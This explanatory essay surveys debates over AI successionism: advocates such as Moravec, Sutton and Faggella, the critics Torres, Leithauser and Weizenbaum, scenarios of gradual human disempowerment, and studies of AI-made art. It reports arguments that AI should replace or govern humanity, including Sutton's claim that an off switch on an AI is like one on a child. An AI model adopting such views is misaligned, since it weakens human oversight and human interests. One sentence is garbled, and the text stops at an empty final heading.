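# Do visions of machine successors leave out culture, meaning and human identity? The critiques and the replies

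## What machine-successor visions propose

A machine successor is an artificial intelligence, or a population of them, that replaces humanity as the leading form of intelligent life. Since the 1980s, some roboticists, philosophers and technology executives have argued that people should build such successors and let them inherit the world. Successionism is now the name for the view that this takeover would be good, or that people should accept it, even if humans die out. Critics object that these futures have little room for art, culture and the meaning of human lives, and that nobody has the right to choose such a future for everyone else.

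Before the idea had a name, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1987 that machines would grow from simple devices into "something transcending everything we know", and that people could take pride when those machines called themselves our descendants. He developed the idea in his book *Mind Children* (1988), in which the machines are humanity's offspring and inherit human culture. *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity* (Wright, 2026) traces the idea from Moravec's 1987 prediction into the young technology industry, where the counterculture of the 1960s was turning into a start-up culture influenced by science fiction.

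### Three proposals

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from running together three proposals that differ in what happens to a person alive today.

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to change themselves far beyond present human limits. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, gives as examples an indefinitely long life, a new sense such as echolocation, and mathematical skill to rival that of the great twentieth-century mathematician John von Neumann. None of this requires a machine successor. In a 2006 essay quoted in The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described what such a life could be like: you have just turned 170, you feel stronger than ever, and you have invented entirely new art forms. Someone like that may be a posthuman, a being that descends from humans, or that humans made, but that is too different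 to count as human. This posthuman, though, would once have been human and would have lived through every step of the change.

Some visions propose that humans merge with machines or move into them. Mind uploading means copying the working pattern of a brain into a computer so that the mind runs there. In *Sarah Bakewell on Posthumanism, Transhumanism*, Bakewell quotes with some dismay a passage in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil foresaw a "vastly expanded human intelligence (predominantly nonbiological)" spreading through the universe. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, gave a more defensive reason for merging in an older interview reported in Axios' *Elon Musk*. He said that digital intelligence will far exceed biological intelligence, so humans must merge with machines to survive the threat. Merging appeals because, in principle, nobody has to be left behind. An important open question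 is whether an uploaded mind would be the same person whose brain was scanned.

Under the remaining proposal, engineers build artificial minds from scratch, and those minds replace humans instead of transforming them. The philosopher Émile P. Torres compares this to releasing an invasive species on an island. Moravec mixed the last two proposals. By Wright's account, he expected human minds to leave their failing bodies for code and robots to succeed us as descendants, which is one reason both uploaders and replacers can claim him.

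In a milder form of replacement, machines could take over the leading role while humans survive. Torres describes a scenario document called "AI 2040", in which people willingly hand all power to superintelligent machines (machines far more capable than any human) that have proved trustworthy and virtuous. The machines then build a utopia where everyone survives but humans no longer make any important decisions. Machine takeover therefore does not have to mean human extinction, and quite a few people in this debate hope for the first but dread the second.

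### The advocates of replacement

The most eminent scientist among them is Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, who received the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, in 2025. He told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, that AIs are unlike other inventions because they resemble children. He asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. The comparison makes an off switch, an ordinary precaution on any dangerous machine, look cruel. When the reporter asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton replied that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA".

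Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, took a similar position earlier, though it is known mainly through other people's recollections. The physicist Max Tegmark recalled in his book *Life 3.0* that Page argued at a 2015 birthday party for Musk that "digital life is the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* cites the book by way of the Wall Street Journal. Musk gave his own version in an interview with Tablet magazine on 1 December 2026, which 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) published in Chinese translation. By his account, he said at the party that humans must still exist in the future, alongside any machine consciousness. Page called him a speciesist, someone who favours a being merely because of its species, and Musk asked him whose side he was on. Musk describes the exchange as the last straw that led him to found OpenAI as a counterweight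 to Google. This is Musk's account of his own motives, and Page's side is missing.

In 2022 the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posts as Based Beff Jezos, launched effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible. Verdon calls it a "meta-religion" of faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems, and has written that it "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Its wealthy supporters include the investor Marc Andreessen, who named e/acc thinkers among his patron saints, and Garry Tan, head of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, who put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company. It is hard to tell from this how far either man shares Verdon's indifference to biology, since many people who want faster technology have no interest in a world without humans.

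These details about Verdon come from the journalist Sigal Samuel's May 2026 Vox article, *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*, which is also the fullest account of successionists meeting in person. In September 2025, Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on the idea of a "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond humans that people would want it to replace them. Attendees included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and people from think tanks that shape US government policy on AI. To attend, Samuel had to agree to name only the keynote speakers.

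Faggella asked his audience not to "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes". He suggested that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, a flame that humanity currently carries. If AI could carry it further and reach forms of bliss and moral value that humans cannot imagine, he suggested, people should let it. The audience applauded loudly. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the room that AI could simply be a tool for human flourishing, Faggella congratulated him on his bravery, since this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

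The guests disagreed, and Samuel heard all three proposals over drinks afterwards. Some were transhumanists who hoped to keep some version of humanity going, and others wanted descendants that leave humanity behind. A biologist wanted AI to work out how best to merge with people and then direct its own evolution, and therefore theirs. He added that only a select group of humans would make it through. A researcher from a major AI company did not mind if no humans survived, because the machines had trained on human text and the human spirit would live on in them in some sense. "So on the cosmic level," he said, "I'm okay with it." Samuel's account covers one evening among guests whom Faggella had chosen, so it cannot show how common these opinions are inside the companies whose staff attended.

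### The dispute over the word "successionism"

Samuel applies the word "successionist" to people who think that AI is humanity's rightful heir and that it would be wrong to restrain AI, or even to align it with human values. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on how such ideologies spread, defines the idea more broadly, as any outlook that presents humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable instead of as a catastrophe. An engineer who thinks an AI takeover is inevitable and has made peace with it might fit this definition but not Samuel's.

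Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the term "successionist" is too narrow. According to Torres, many influential people in Silicon Valley want posthumans to take over from our biological species, perhaps soon, but they want those posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves and dislike the idea of alien machines pushing everyone aside. The term does not cover these people, so a reader who knows only that term will conclude that the end of humanity appeals to a few people like Faggella and that everyone else in the industry opposes it.

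Torres sees a two-step agenda of creating or becoming a posthuman species and then letting it replace humanity. Torres distinguishes this replacement view from the coexistence view, which accepts the creation of posthumans but wants ordinary humans to continue beside them. Torres thinks coexistence would not last. Once posthumans ran science, the economy and politics, they would have little reason to keep unmodified people, who would serve no purpose and still use up finite resources.

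On this reasoning, Torres counts Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as favouring human extinction, because he has argued that "we" can survive superintelligence only by merging with it and has signed up with a company, Nectome, to have his brain digitised. Torres also includes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for writing that digital human minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations", but grants that Amodei would probably never say in public that the species should die out. Torres even includes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for warning that AI may kill everyone, because he has wondered aloud whether humans are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around.

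Torres's argument is weakest where it moves from what these people hope for to what Torres expects to follow. If Amodei hopes for longer and better lives, and for people who want no part of it to be able to go on as they are, he may be naive about what posthumans would tolerate, but that doesn't mean he wants extinction. The argument about resources is also too quick, because people protect forests and whales that do nothing for the economy, although their record is not reassuring. Brennan also doubts Torres's larger framework, and questions whether "TESCREAL" is a useful term. Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym for a loose family of Silicon Valley beliefs beginning with transhumanism.

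About the word itself Torres seems to me-too critics and friends of technology alike to have a point.

*Why I am not a successionist*, whose writer thinks the risk of an AI catastrophe is low, similarly complains that even among people who work on AI safety, a large fraction would accept humanity's replacement by a sufficiently advanced and aligned AI.

### Musk's "biological bootloader"

On 5 October 2026, the day before Torres's article appeared, Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that loads a computer's main system at startup and is not needed after that.

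Musk had earlier used the same image to express worry. In August 2014 he hoped that humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" and said that this was, unfortunately, increasingly probable. In April 2025 he repeated that this increasingly seemed to be the case, but without the words "hope" and "unfortunately". Arena's *The Silicon Man* sets the two posts side by side. By October 2026 Musk was treating the outcome he had once feared as a kind of success.

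Several readers took Musk's new post as a confession, and *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects their reactions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that the richest man in the world was "ready to replace humans with machines". Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist, thought that Musk had torn off a mask and burned it. Dean Ball of OpenAI took Musk to be claiming that people are building a successor species, and asked another user whether Musk was right. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) interpreted the post more calmly, as a new version of Musk's old warning that kept his worries about AI safety.

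The post does not settle the matter, because Musk named a condition for success but didn't say what happens to the bootloader afterwards. He said more in the Tablet interview two months later. Wilkins (2026), in *Elon Musk Says Common People Are Just NPCs With Limited Dialogue Trees*, picked out his remark that many people talk like the scripted characters in a video game. But in the translation by 虎嗅网, Musk also says that humans should not step aside. He expects digital intelligence to exceed biological intelligence millions of times over, but nobody knows how robust it is, and he wants people to remain as a last backstop. His preferred future is that of Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, where friendly superintelligent machines look after humans and help them to multiply and be happy.

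Going by his own statements, Musk accepts that machines will take over but rejects human extinction. Marcus was therefore wrong about replacement if it means humans disappearing, but right that Musk expects them to lose first place. Musk's position also varies a lot with the occasion. He has described humans as merging with machines, booting them up, and living under their care.

### Three complaints

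*The billionaires who think humanity is just a warm-up act* reports that Musk has also agreed with a post predicting that content from humans will one day count as "slop", the internet's word for worthless machine-made text and pictures. Remarks like this show what troubles the critics, who rely on the concepts of culture, meaning and identity. Culture is the works, practices, languages and skills that people learn from one another and hand on. Meaning is what makes a life or an activity worth caring about, beyond the pleasure in it. Identity is what makes a person or a people the same one over time, and so determines what counts as surviving.

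One complaint is that these visions leave out something valuable. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Should The Future Be Human?*, lists what an AI successor would need for him to accept it, including consciousness, separate individuals instead of a hive mind, and art, science, philosophy and curiosity. He notes that some of these would develop whatever the AI's goal. A machine whose only goal was making paperclips would study physics to build better paperclip machines, but it might have no use for music. A proponent can answer this complaint by improving the design, and some visions included art from the start. Bostrom's 170-year-old invents new arts and listens to music. The complaint is strongest against visions in which machines replace humans, because the builders have no human artist to carry forward.

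A different objection is that succession would destroy something good, even if the successors compose, paint and wonder about the stars. The people who now do these things would be gone, along with the children they might have had. *Why I am not a successionist* favours a future in which our actual descendants spread over the planets, even if they spread more slowly and total wellbeing were lower. Designing better successors does not answer this objection, so a proponent has to show that the loss is worth it or that nothing of value has really gone.

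Some humanists extend this complaint to all three proposals. Bakewell finds that people who want humanity to withdraw from the Earth and people who want to inflate it into something godlike both see present humanity as a mistake or a stage to leave behind. She cannot happily contemplate either prospect. In *The penalty of Adams*, Ćirković (2026) calls the supposed symmetry between transhumanism and antihumanism false. Wanting more from human life is clearly different from wanting less of it, since a woman who takes a drug to live to 170, for example, has not destroyed anyone.

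Critics also object that the wrong people are choosing. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told the Wall Street Journal that few people believe humanity should get out of the way, but that they "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence", a remark that Futurism repeats. Altman once imagined an outsider asking, "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?" Torres says that approximately all of the 8.3 billion people alive oppose the vision, though this figure is rhetorical, not measured. Torres also considers the reply that most people have never heard the vision properly described and would come round if they did, but finds it highly dubious.

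That question is about legitimacy, or whether those who make a decision have the right to make it for everyone it binds. It would remain even if the successors were conscious, artistic and kind, because a good outcome does not give anyone the authority to impose it. Conversely, if everyone on Earth freely voted to hand over to machines, nobody could complain that power had been seized, but music and other culture might still disappear.

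## Whether human art and culture would survive without people

In *No Loyalty to DNA*, his New Yorker review of Moravec's *Mind Children*, Brad Leithauser (1989) asked how the art that people have kept for centuries would survive the move to Moravec's world. He enjoyed the book and called it a tonic, but he noted that Moravec treated lightly the possibility that a human being who cannot die is not a human being. Leithauser thought this mattered especially for art.

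Leithauser's examples were Hamlet wondering about the country from which nobody returns, a Japanese woodblock print of rice harvesters, and *Gilgamesh*, the Mesopotamian epic about a king who goes looking for eternal life and comes home without it. He thought people today can appreciate such works, despite their distance in time and place, because of "our kindred uncertainty and helplessness in the face of death". He expected the art made in Moravec's world to be extraordinary, but it would in effect be in a new language, and he expected much of what people now revere to "suffer in translation".

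### The argument from death

The argument is that people understand works from distant lives because they share the makers' helplessness before death. Minds that cannot die do not share it, so on this view they would fail to understand much of what people revere.

The obvious objection to the premise about shared helplessness is that people love works from lives nothing like their own. Atheists weep at Bach's Passions, and people who have never planted anything hang prints of rice harvesters on the wall. Leithauser can answer that such differences are exactly the gulf he meant, and that all these admirers are still mortal. But this also makes the premise very hard to test, because no reader has ever been immortal and nobody can check whether an immortal would get anything out of *Hamlet*.

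Small children come closest to being a counterexample. A four-year-old with hardly any idea of death enjoys songs, jokes and stories, and quite a lot of adult art, such as a fugue, a carpet or most comedy, doesn't seem to depend on that idea either. Leithauser wrote only that appreciation "generally" requires the bridge, and the harvesters are his weakest example. Still, the four-year-old would miss most of what Hamlet is talking about. The premise seems true of tragedy, elegy and much religious art, which would be a great loss, but doubtful for art as a whole.

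Utnapishtim, the survivor of the flood in *Gilgamesh*, is an awkward case for Leithauser. He is one of the characters who speak most clearly about death, yet the gods have granted him eternal life. He was born mortal, though, and presumably remembers it. If that memory is enough, someone who had moved from a brain into a machine might still be able to read the poem, and Leithauser's worry would apply mainly to minds that engineers had built from scratch.

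It is also unclear how far the machines would escape death. Moravec wrote that a mind aspiring to immortality "must be prepared to adapt constantly from the inside", and after enough adapting there may be little left of the original mind. Such machines could know something about loss. But Hamlet fears death as a place from which no one returns, and it is hard to see how a machine restored from yesterday's backup could share that fear.

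So the argument supports roughly what Leithauser wrote, but nothing stronger. Translation loses some of a work but not all of it. Most people who know *Gilgamesh* already read it in translation, with gaps where the clay tablets have broken.

### Moravec's replies

In *Mind Children*, Moravec described culture as a huge and growing body of information that people keep outside their genes, in nervous systems, libraries and computers. He granted that culture "still depends utterly on biological human beings", but said that machines were doing more of the upkeep every year. Once they could maintain and improve themselves, culture could pass directly from one generation of machines to the next. In his article *After Life*, culture loses its "limiting Darwinian roots" and continues much faster without them.

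Death plays almost the opposite role in Moravec's argument from the one it plays in Leithauser's. Moravec complained that "too many hard-earned aspects of our mental existence simply die with us." He had a point, because a culture loses a song when the last person who knows it dies without teaching it to anyone.

Moravec gave further answers to the science fiction writer Charles Platt in *Superhumanism*, a 1995 profile for Wired. Platt mentioned critics who found the vision inhuman because it lacked the culture and art that seem central to our identity. Moravec's replies are scattered through the conversation and do not fit together very well.

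One of them is that nothing would end. The robots would be "a continuation of us", and would not mean our extinction any more than children mean the extinction of their parents. At first they would learn everything they know from people and imitate our goals and methods. But children normally grow up among adults who sing to them and correct their grammar, and the generations share a culture for some decades. Moravec also told Platt that humanity would not last long once machines from space took an interest in the Earth. He did not expect the robots to stay like us, either. Jim Holt (1998), in *Dr. Moravec's Cabinet of Wonders*, a review of the later book *Robot*, reports Moravec's prediction that superminds would have concerns as remote from ours as ours are from those of bacteria. If that is right, *Hamlet* would have almost no place in their culture.

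Moravec also argued that the machines could bring everything back. They would take an interest in people for the same reason that people study the origins of life. With enough computing power, they could trace atomic events backwards and re-create all of human civilisation as a simulation, including everyone who had lived in it. He added, with amusement, that they could use data compression to remove "the redundant stuff that isn't important".

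The mathematician Roger Penrose reviewed *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books in February 1990 and called the idea of computing every detail of the past "a total misconception". He argued that nobody could know the present state of the world accurately enough to run the equations of physics backwards, however powerful the computer. If Penrose is right, the machines would inherit whatever people had recorded and would have to guess at the rest.

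The joke about compression also raises the problem of who decides which details don't matter. Some compression methods allow the original to be rebuilt exactly, but others discard detail permanently. The designers of music files, for instance, discard sounds that people would hardly notice. In Moravec's future, machines would set the standard. Forty nearly identical versions of a folk song contain a lot of redundancy, but the small differences between villages may be what the singers like most about it.

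Later in the interview Moravec seemed to lose interest in preserving anything. "Do we really want more of what we have now?" he asked. "More millennia of the same old human soap opera?" He described life as "a set of stories," and thought that people had already played out most of the interesting scenarios and that the future would bring far more interesting stories.

This is a different argument, and it undermines the others, since there is little reason to carry human culture forward if it has run out of material. It also assumes that a culture is worth having for the novelty of its plots. People go back to *Hamlet* knowing who dies. Parents still value their child's first words, though almost every child learns to talk. Even actual soap operas keep their audiences for decades with familiar plots, largely because viewers have come to care about the characters.

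### The reactions of Penrose and Weizenbaum

Penrose described as "horrific" a passage in which a robot surgeon replaces a conscious patient's brain, layer by layer, with computer simulations. The patient can press a button to compare each simulation with the living tissue, and is supposed to feel no difference. Penrose thought this proved very little, because as more of the brain was replaced, less of the person would remain to notice what was missing, and awareness could fade away undetected.

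Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, was angrier. He had fled Nazi Germany as a boy in 1936 and was famous for ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist. Platt reports that Weizenbaum thought *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. In a lecture in Klagenfurt on 1 February 1990, Weizenbaum used the book as his example of what AI researchers regarded as a positive vision. He deliberately used a Nazi phrase in the lecture's title, *Künstliche Intelligenz als Endlösung der Menschenfrage* ("artificial intelligence as the final solution of the human question").

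He doubted that the programme was technically possible, but didn't think this was the important question. He told his audience that he had read perhaps 25 reviews of the book, and every one had asked whether the programme could be carried out. The idea itself frightened him, because people who get used to the thought that humanity will soon disappear anyway, with little lost, may come to find nuclear war less terrible.

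Years later, in *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, the media scholar Bernhard Pörksen asked Weizenbaum what an AI professor's fantasies had in common with Nazi racial mania. Weizenbaum replied that Moravec obviously did not practise the Hitler salute in front of the mirror, but that the two shared the degradation of human beings and the dream of a perfect new man. He argued that metaphors such as "vermin" had made mass murder easier, and that "meat machine", an expression of his MIT colleague Marvin Minsky, could also make the end of humanity seem bearable.

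The comparison is unfair to Moravec in one important way, because he expected people to choose his future and did not single out anyone as unworthy of life. Weizenbaum had a stronger case against the casual claim that little would be lost. He understood his colleagues to mean that robots would pass on everything valuable in human culture. He thought this view rested on a false picture of the human being as a pattern that a machine can copy, with the body left over as mere jelly.

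### Information, works and practice

Weizenbaum used a Beethoven string quartet on a compact disc to show what copying a person in digital form would mean. On the disc the quartet is a number, a very long row of zeros and ones, and the thousandth copy is as good as the first. He believed it followed that a composer could write numbers instead of music and that the world would no longer need instruments or players, so the cellist Rostropovich and the tenor Plácido Domingo would be superfluous.

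The example mixes up three things that people call culture. The first is information, which is anything a machine can copy, such as the digits on the disc or the letters of a text. The second is works, such as the quartet itself, which people can find in a good performance, a bad one or a printed score. The third is practice, in which people compose, rehearse, teach pupils and argue about how fast to play the slow movement. Moravec was surely right that information could outlast humanity, but it is harder to say whether works and practices could.

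If nobody ever opened a perfect archive of every text, film and recording, the information would survive but the practice of culture would have stopped. Something like this happened to *Gilgamesh*, whose tablets lay buried and unread for about two thousand years until scholars in the nineteenth century learned to read the script. The poem presumably still existed in the meantime, but only as something that readers might one day recover, and it needed readers who could make sense of a man's terror at losing his friend.

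Weizenbaum made the same case with a more ordinary example. During the Vietnam War his eldest daughter, who was studying nineteenth-century French women's writing, called him in distress and asked what right she had to sit in a library. He told her to go out and protest, but not to give up the library altogether, because this literature would disappear if nobody studied it. He meant that the works would disappear, even though the books would still be on the shelves.

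A language with recordings but no speakers is a slightly different case. With a decent grammar and dictionary, a patient listener can follow the recorded stories, so some of the works survive along with the information. But nobody makes new jokes in the language, laughs at them or points out mistakes. The death of the last speaker seems to be a real loss, which suggests that culture is more than stored information. The loss need not be final, though. Hebrew had hardly any native speakers for many centuries before it became an everyday language again, and its revival was easier because Jews had kept praying, reading and writing in it.

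The AI researcher at the 2025 New York symposium told Vox that the human spirit would live on because the machines had been trained on human text. This claim goes beyond the survival of an archive. A language model can continue a story or explain why a line is funny, and in that sense it is more like a reader than an archive. But the text it was trained on contains only what people managed to write down. Weizenbaum argued that people know a great deal that they cannot say, and that poets write poems because they keep trying to say it and never fully succeed.

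Weizenbaum's favourite example was a hand on someone's shoulder. It means one thing to a young man in a library who has just quarrelled with his girlfriend, and another to a criminal in a station waiting room. He told his audience that you need a shoulder to understand it. Today's language models can explain both scenes quite well without having a shoulder, which he probably would not have expected. He could still reply that they are repeating what people with shoulders have written. But people who have never been arrested can follow the station scene, so understanding an experience does not require having lived through it. How much bodily experience it does require is an open question, and the answer affects far more art than Leithauser's point about death does.

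Moravec's case is strongest for a song tradition that only machines keep up. Suppose machines sing the songs of a mountain valley, teach them to newer machines, drop old verses and invent others, and disagree about which version is correct. This practice has participants, so a critic who thinks that culture is something participants do cannot dismiss it merely because the participants are machines.

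If machines replaced people, there may be nobody conscious left to experience the art that survived. Penrose set out three views about minds and computers. The first is that being conscious is just carrying out the right computation. The second, which he associated with the philosopher John Searle, is that a computer could imitate everything a brain does without being conscious. In that case, "insentient robots" could rule the planet and sing beautifully. Penrose preferred the third view, that conscious thought involves physical processes no computer can reproduce, and he concluded that computers would never achieve real insight or intelligence. His forecast of what machines can do has aged badly, but that does not settle whether they feel anything.

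The other doubt is what the songs would be for. A lullaby is for getting a child to sleep and a lament is for somebody who has died, and the machines may have neither children nor dead. Traditions do outlive their uses. Sailors sang shanties while hauling ropes, and people now sing them in pubs, but these singers still breathe and tire as the sailors did. In a 1997 talk, *The Senses Have No Future*, Moravec predicted that all our senses would become obsolete once computers could put messages directly into the thinking parts of the brain, and a song would be a very odd thing to make for a mind that has no use for hearing.

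The machines might still have a living tradition descended from the valley's, much as modern English descends from a language that few English speakers can now read. That tradition would have some value, but the people of the valley would have no part in it.

### How people could lose their part in culture while still alive

People could lose that part without anybody dying. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen through a long series of ordinary choices, without a machine revolt. The paper counts beliefs, customs and values as culture, along with art and media, and treats each one as a variant that competes with others to spread.

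Until now, every cultural variant has needed people to carry it. Recipes, crafts and ways of settling disputes often spread because they helped the people who adopted them. Harmful ideas spread too, but an idea that ruined its community tended to disappear with that community. People hardly noticed this crude safeguard because they had never been without it. The printing press and the video camera changed how culture travelled, but people still had to make it and pass it on. Kulveit and colleagues think AI is the first technology that could replace human thinking in all of these roles.

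The process begins with things people want. Most people cannot get unlimited patience and affection from other people, and AI companions can supply something like it. Machines also make songs and stories cheaply and to individual taste, so they can win an audience even where the best human artists are better. As more of social life runs through these systems, people who stay out are at a growing disadvantage. Eventually, people might need an AI go-between to take part in some parts of culture, much as they now need lawyers to deal with the courts.

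When AI systems make, choose and pass on much of the culture, variants that are easy for AIs to understand and transmit have an advantage. An early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users' posted conversations with it and newspaper articles about it went into the training data of later models. Researchers found that a few lines of prompting could bring out Sydney-like behaviour in models from other companies. The character spread partly because machines reproduce it so easily, though it did little harm.

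Societies have slowly learned to cope with spam, online radicalisation and addictive feeds, but AI could produce and refine new conspiracy theories or ideologies faster than people can develop resistance to them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible outcomes, and in one of them, relative disempowerment, human culture flourishes but is marginal. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, but whose cultures have little influence in the states around them. Human artists might work in small niches, direct machines that do most of the making, or tailor their work to AI audiences.

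In absolute disempowerment, culture changes too fast for people to understand, or becomes harmful to them. An ideology that machines can spread no longer needs living people to survive, so there is no longer any limit on how much it can harm them. At the extreme, AI systems make culture for themselves, and people take part only by having their behaviour managed.

The comparison with Indigenous peoples is useful but imperfect. Conquest, removal and schools that punished children for speaking their own languages did much of the damage to Indigenous cultures, whereas in this account people's own choices lead to the damage. The comparison also shows how much can survive, since Indigenous cultures still have living participants and have mainly lost the power to steer the larger society. The rest of the argument is a chain of plausible mechanisms, and the paper has no measurements of how far along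 that chain anyone is.

Chess is a fair counterexample. Computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s, and millions of people still play each other. Where the point of an activity is to do it yourself, a better machine may not matter much. But in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Jack Despain Zhou (2026) gives an example from a hobby, where one would expect people to keep doing things themselves. Zhou watched a friend ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to beat the record for the fastest completion of the video game *Pokémon Blue*, in a category where players build runs with software tools. The friend had never attempted a speedrun of it, but had a new world record after a couple of days of prompting. Zhou also went to a talk by someone Zhou had wanted to hear and found the slides full of text that Claude had obviously written.

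Nobody forced either of them, and each step was small and convenient. The process resembles Penrose's worry about the patient on the operating table, applied to a whole culture instead of a brain. If people stop writing their own talks and songs, fewer of them will be able to notice what has been lost.

David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, has since held workshops on how people might keep their influence after machines match human abilities. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, he says that nobody has yet proposed an especially plausible path that respects human interests.

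As long as people exist, they could in principle revive their art and culture, as they revived spoken Hebrew. But they would have to want to, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that culture shapes what people want as well as reflecting it. Someone who grew up on songs that a machine tailored to them may see no reason to learn an instrument.

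## Whether machines could have art, play and enjoyment of their own

People who doubt that machines could have a culture of their own give three reasons, which they often fail to distinguish. The first is that machines cannot make art. The second is that machines can make art, but nobody would be there to enjoy it. They could keep up the songs of a mountain valley, for example, and get nothing out of singing them. The third reason is economic. Machines in hard competition with each other would soon have no reason to make art or to play.

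### What AI systems can already make

AI systems now write stories and poems, compose and sing songs, and produce pictures and films in almost any style. So anyone who says machines can't make art has to mean either that the results are no good or that they aren't art, however good.

Blind tests have made the complaint about quality hard to defend. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Porter and Machery showed 1,634 people ten poems each, five by a well-known poet and five that ChatGPT had written in that poet's style. People correctly identified whether a poem was by a human or an AI 46.6% of the time, slightly below chance. In a second experiment, 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, such as rhythm and beauty. The researchers told some of them that a human had written the poems, others that an AI had, and the rest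 nothing. People gave lower ratings when they believed the author was an AI, whether or not it was. Those who were told nothing about the author rated the AI poems higher than the human ones.

Porter and Machery suspected that participants preferred ChatGPT's poems because the poems were easier to follow. The participants were not poetry specialists, and a poem that can be fully understood on a first reading has an advantage with such readers, though it may lose that advantage after many rereadings.

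*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) addresses this doubt for short passages of prose. AI systems and writers with graduate training both imitated 50 award-winning authors, and 159 readers, some of them also trained writers, compared the results without knowing which were AI-generated. When the AI worked only from instructions and samples, the expert readers strongly preferred the human writing, with an odds ratio of 0.13 for the AI's quality (1 would mean no preference). After the researchers trained the model further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI's writing, with an odds ratio of 1.87. The study tested only short imitations of existing authors, so it doesn't show that AI can write a novel in a new voice.

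The bias against the AI label is fairly small. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2025), Raj, Berg and Seamans report 16 experiments on creative writing with more than 27,000 people. Telling readers that an AI had been involved lowered their ratings by about 6% on average, and the researchers found the penalty hard to eliminate.

This may be more than prejudice. In the 1930s the forger Han van Meegeren painted a *Supper at Emmaus* that leading critics admired as a Vermeer. The paint is the same today, but hardly anybody admires it in that way, because people care who made a picture and what they were doing when they made it. A reader may likewise mark down an AI's love poem because no one was in love when it was written.

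Machine music hasn't drawn many listeners either. The streaming service Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, but that they make up only 1–3% of streams. Deezer labels these tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, which explains some of the gap. In 2025, up to 85% of the streams of these tracks were fraudulent. Fraudsters usually use software to play a track over and over and collect the royalties, so a fair amount of this music has been made and played by machines without anyone hearing it.

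All these figures measure what people like, so they can't settle whether art has any value for machines. That depends on whether a machine experiences or cares about anything. Even if everyone loved an AI's song, it could mean nothing to the system that made it, and a machine with senses of its own might enjoy a piece that bored every human listener.

A critic can still argue that machine work isn't art, since art expresses something and a machine has nothing to express. That may be right, but it is now a claim about the machine's inner life, so nobody can refute it by pointing to better poems.

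### A Disneyland with no children

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined a civilisation with structures more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, but without a single being who is conscious or whose welfare matters morally. He called this "a society of economic miracles and technological awesomeness, with nobody there to benefit", and compared it to a Disneyland with no children. Scott Alexander quotes the passage in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014).

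The image assumes that something can be intelligent without having experiences. Alexander describes two possibilities in *Should The Future Be Human?*. If we are lucky, consciousness is a basic feature of information processing, and anything clever enough to outcompete us will be at least as conscious as we are. If we are unlucky, only a few kinds of information processing produce it, as in Peter Watts's novel *Blindsight*. Alexander is inclined to worry, because human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves and existing AIs have nothing like them. This is rather weak evidence, because we don't know whether consciousness needs brain waves or they just happen in brains made of cells.

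In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Butlin, Long and colleagues checked AI systems against 14 indicators drawn from leading scientific theories of consciousness. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of the time, but also no obvious technical barrier to building one. Their method works only if one of the theories is roughly right and if being conscious is a matter of carrying out the right computation. Many philosophers deny that second condition.

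If the Disneyland really is empty, would its symphonies be worth anything? The philosopher G. E. Moore considered a similar case in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He asked readers to imagine two worlds that nobody would ever see, one as beautiful as they could make it and the other a heap of filth. He thought it would be better for the beautiful world to exist. On that view, an empty Disneyland would have some value, which could give successionists a little comfort.

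Even if a beautiful world with no one in it had some value, as G. E. Moore thought, it would have very little. Moore also held that the most valuable things we know of are the pleasures of human company and the enjoyment of beautiful objects, and an empty world has neither. Many people don't share his intuition, and those who do may be imagining themselves as spectators without noticing, since it's almost impossible to imagine a beautiful valley without imagining how it looks.

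### Selection against play

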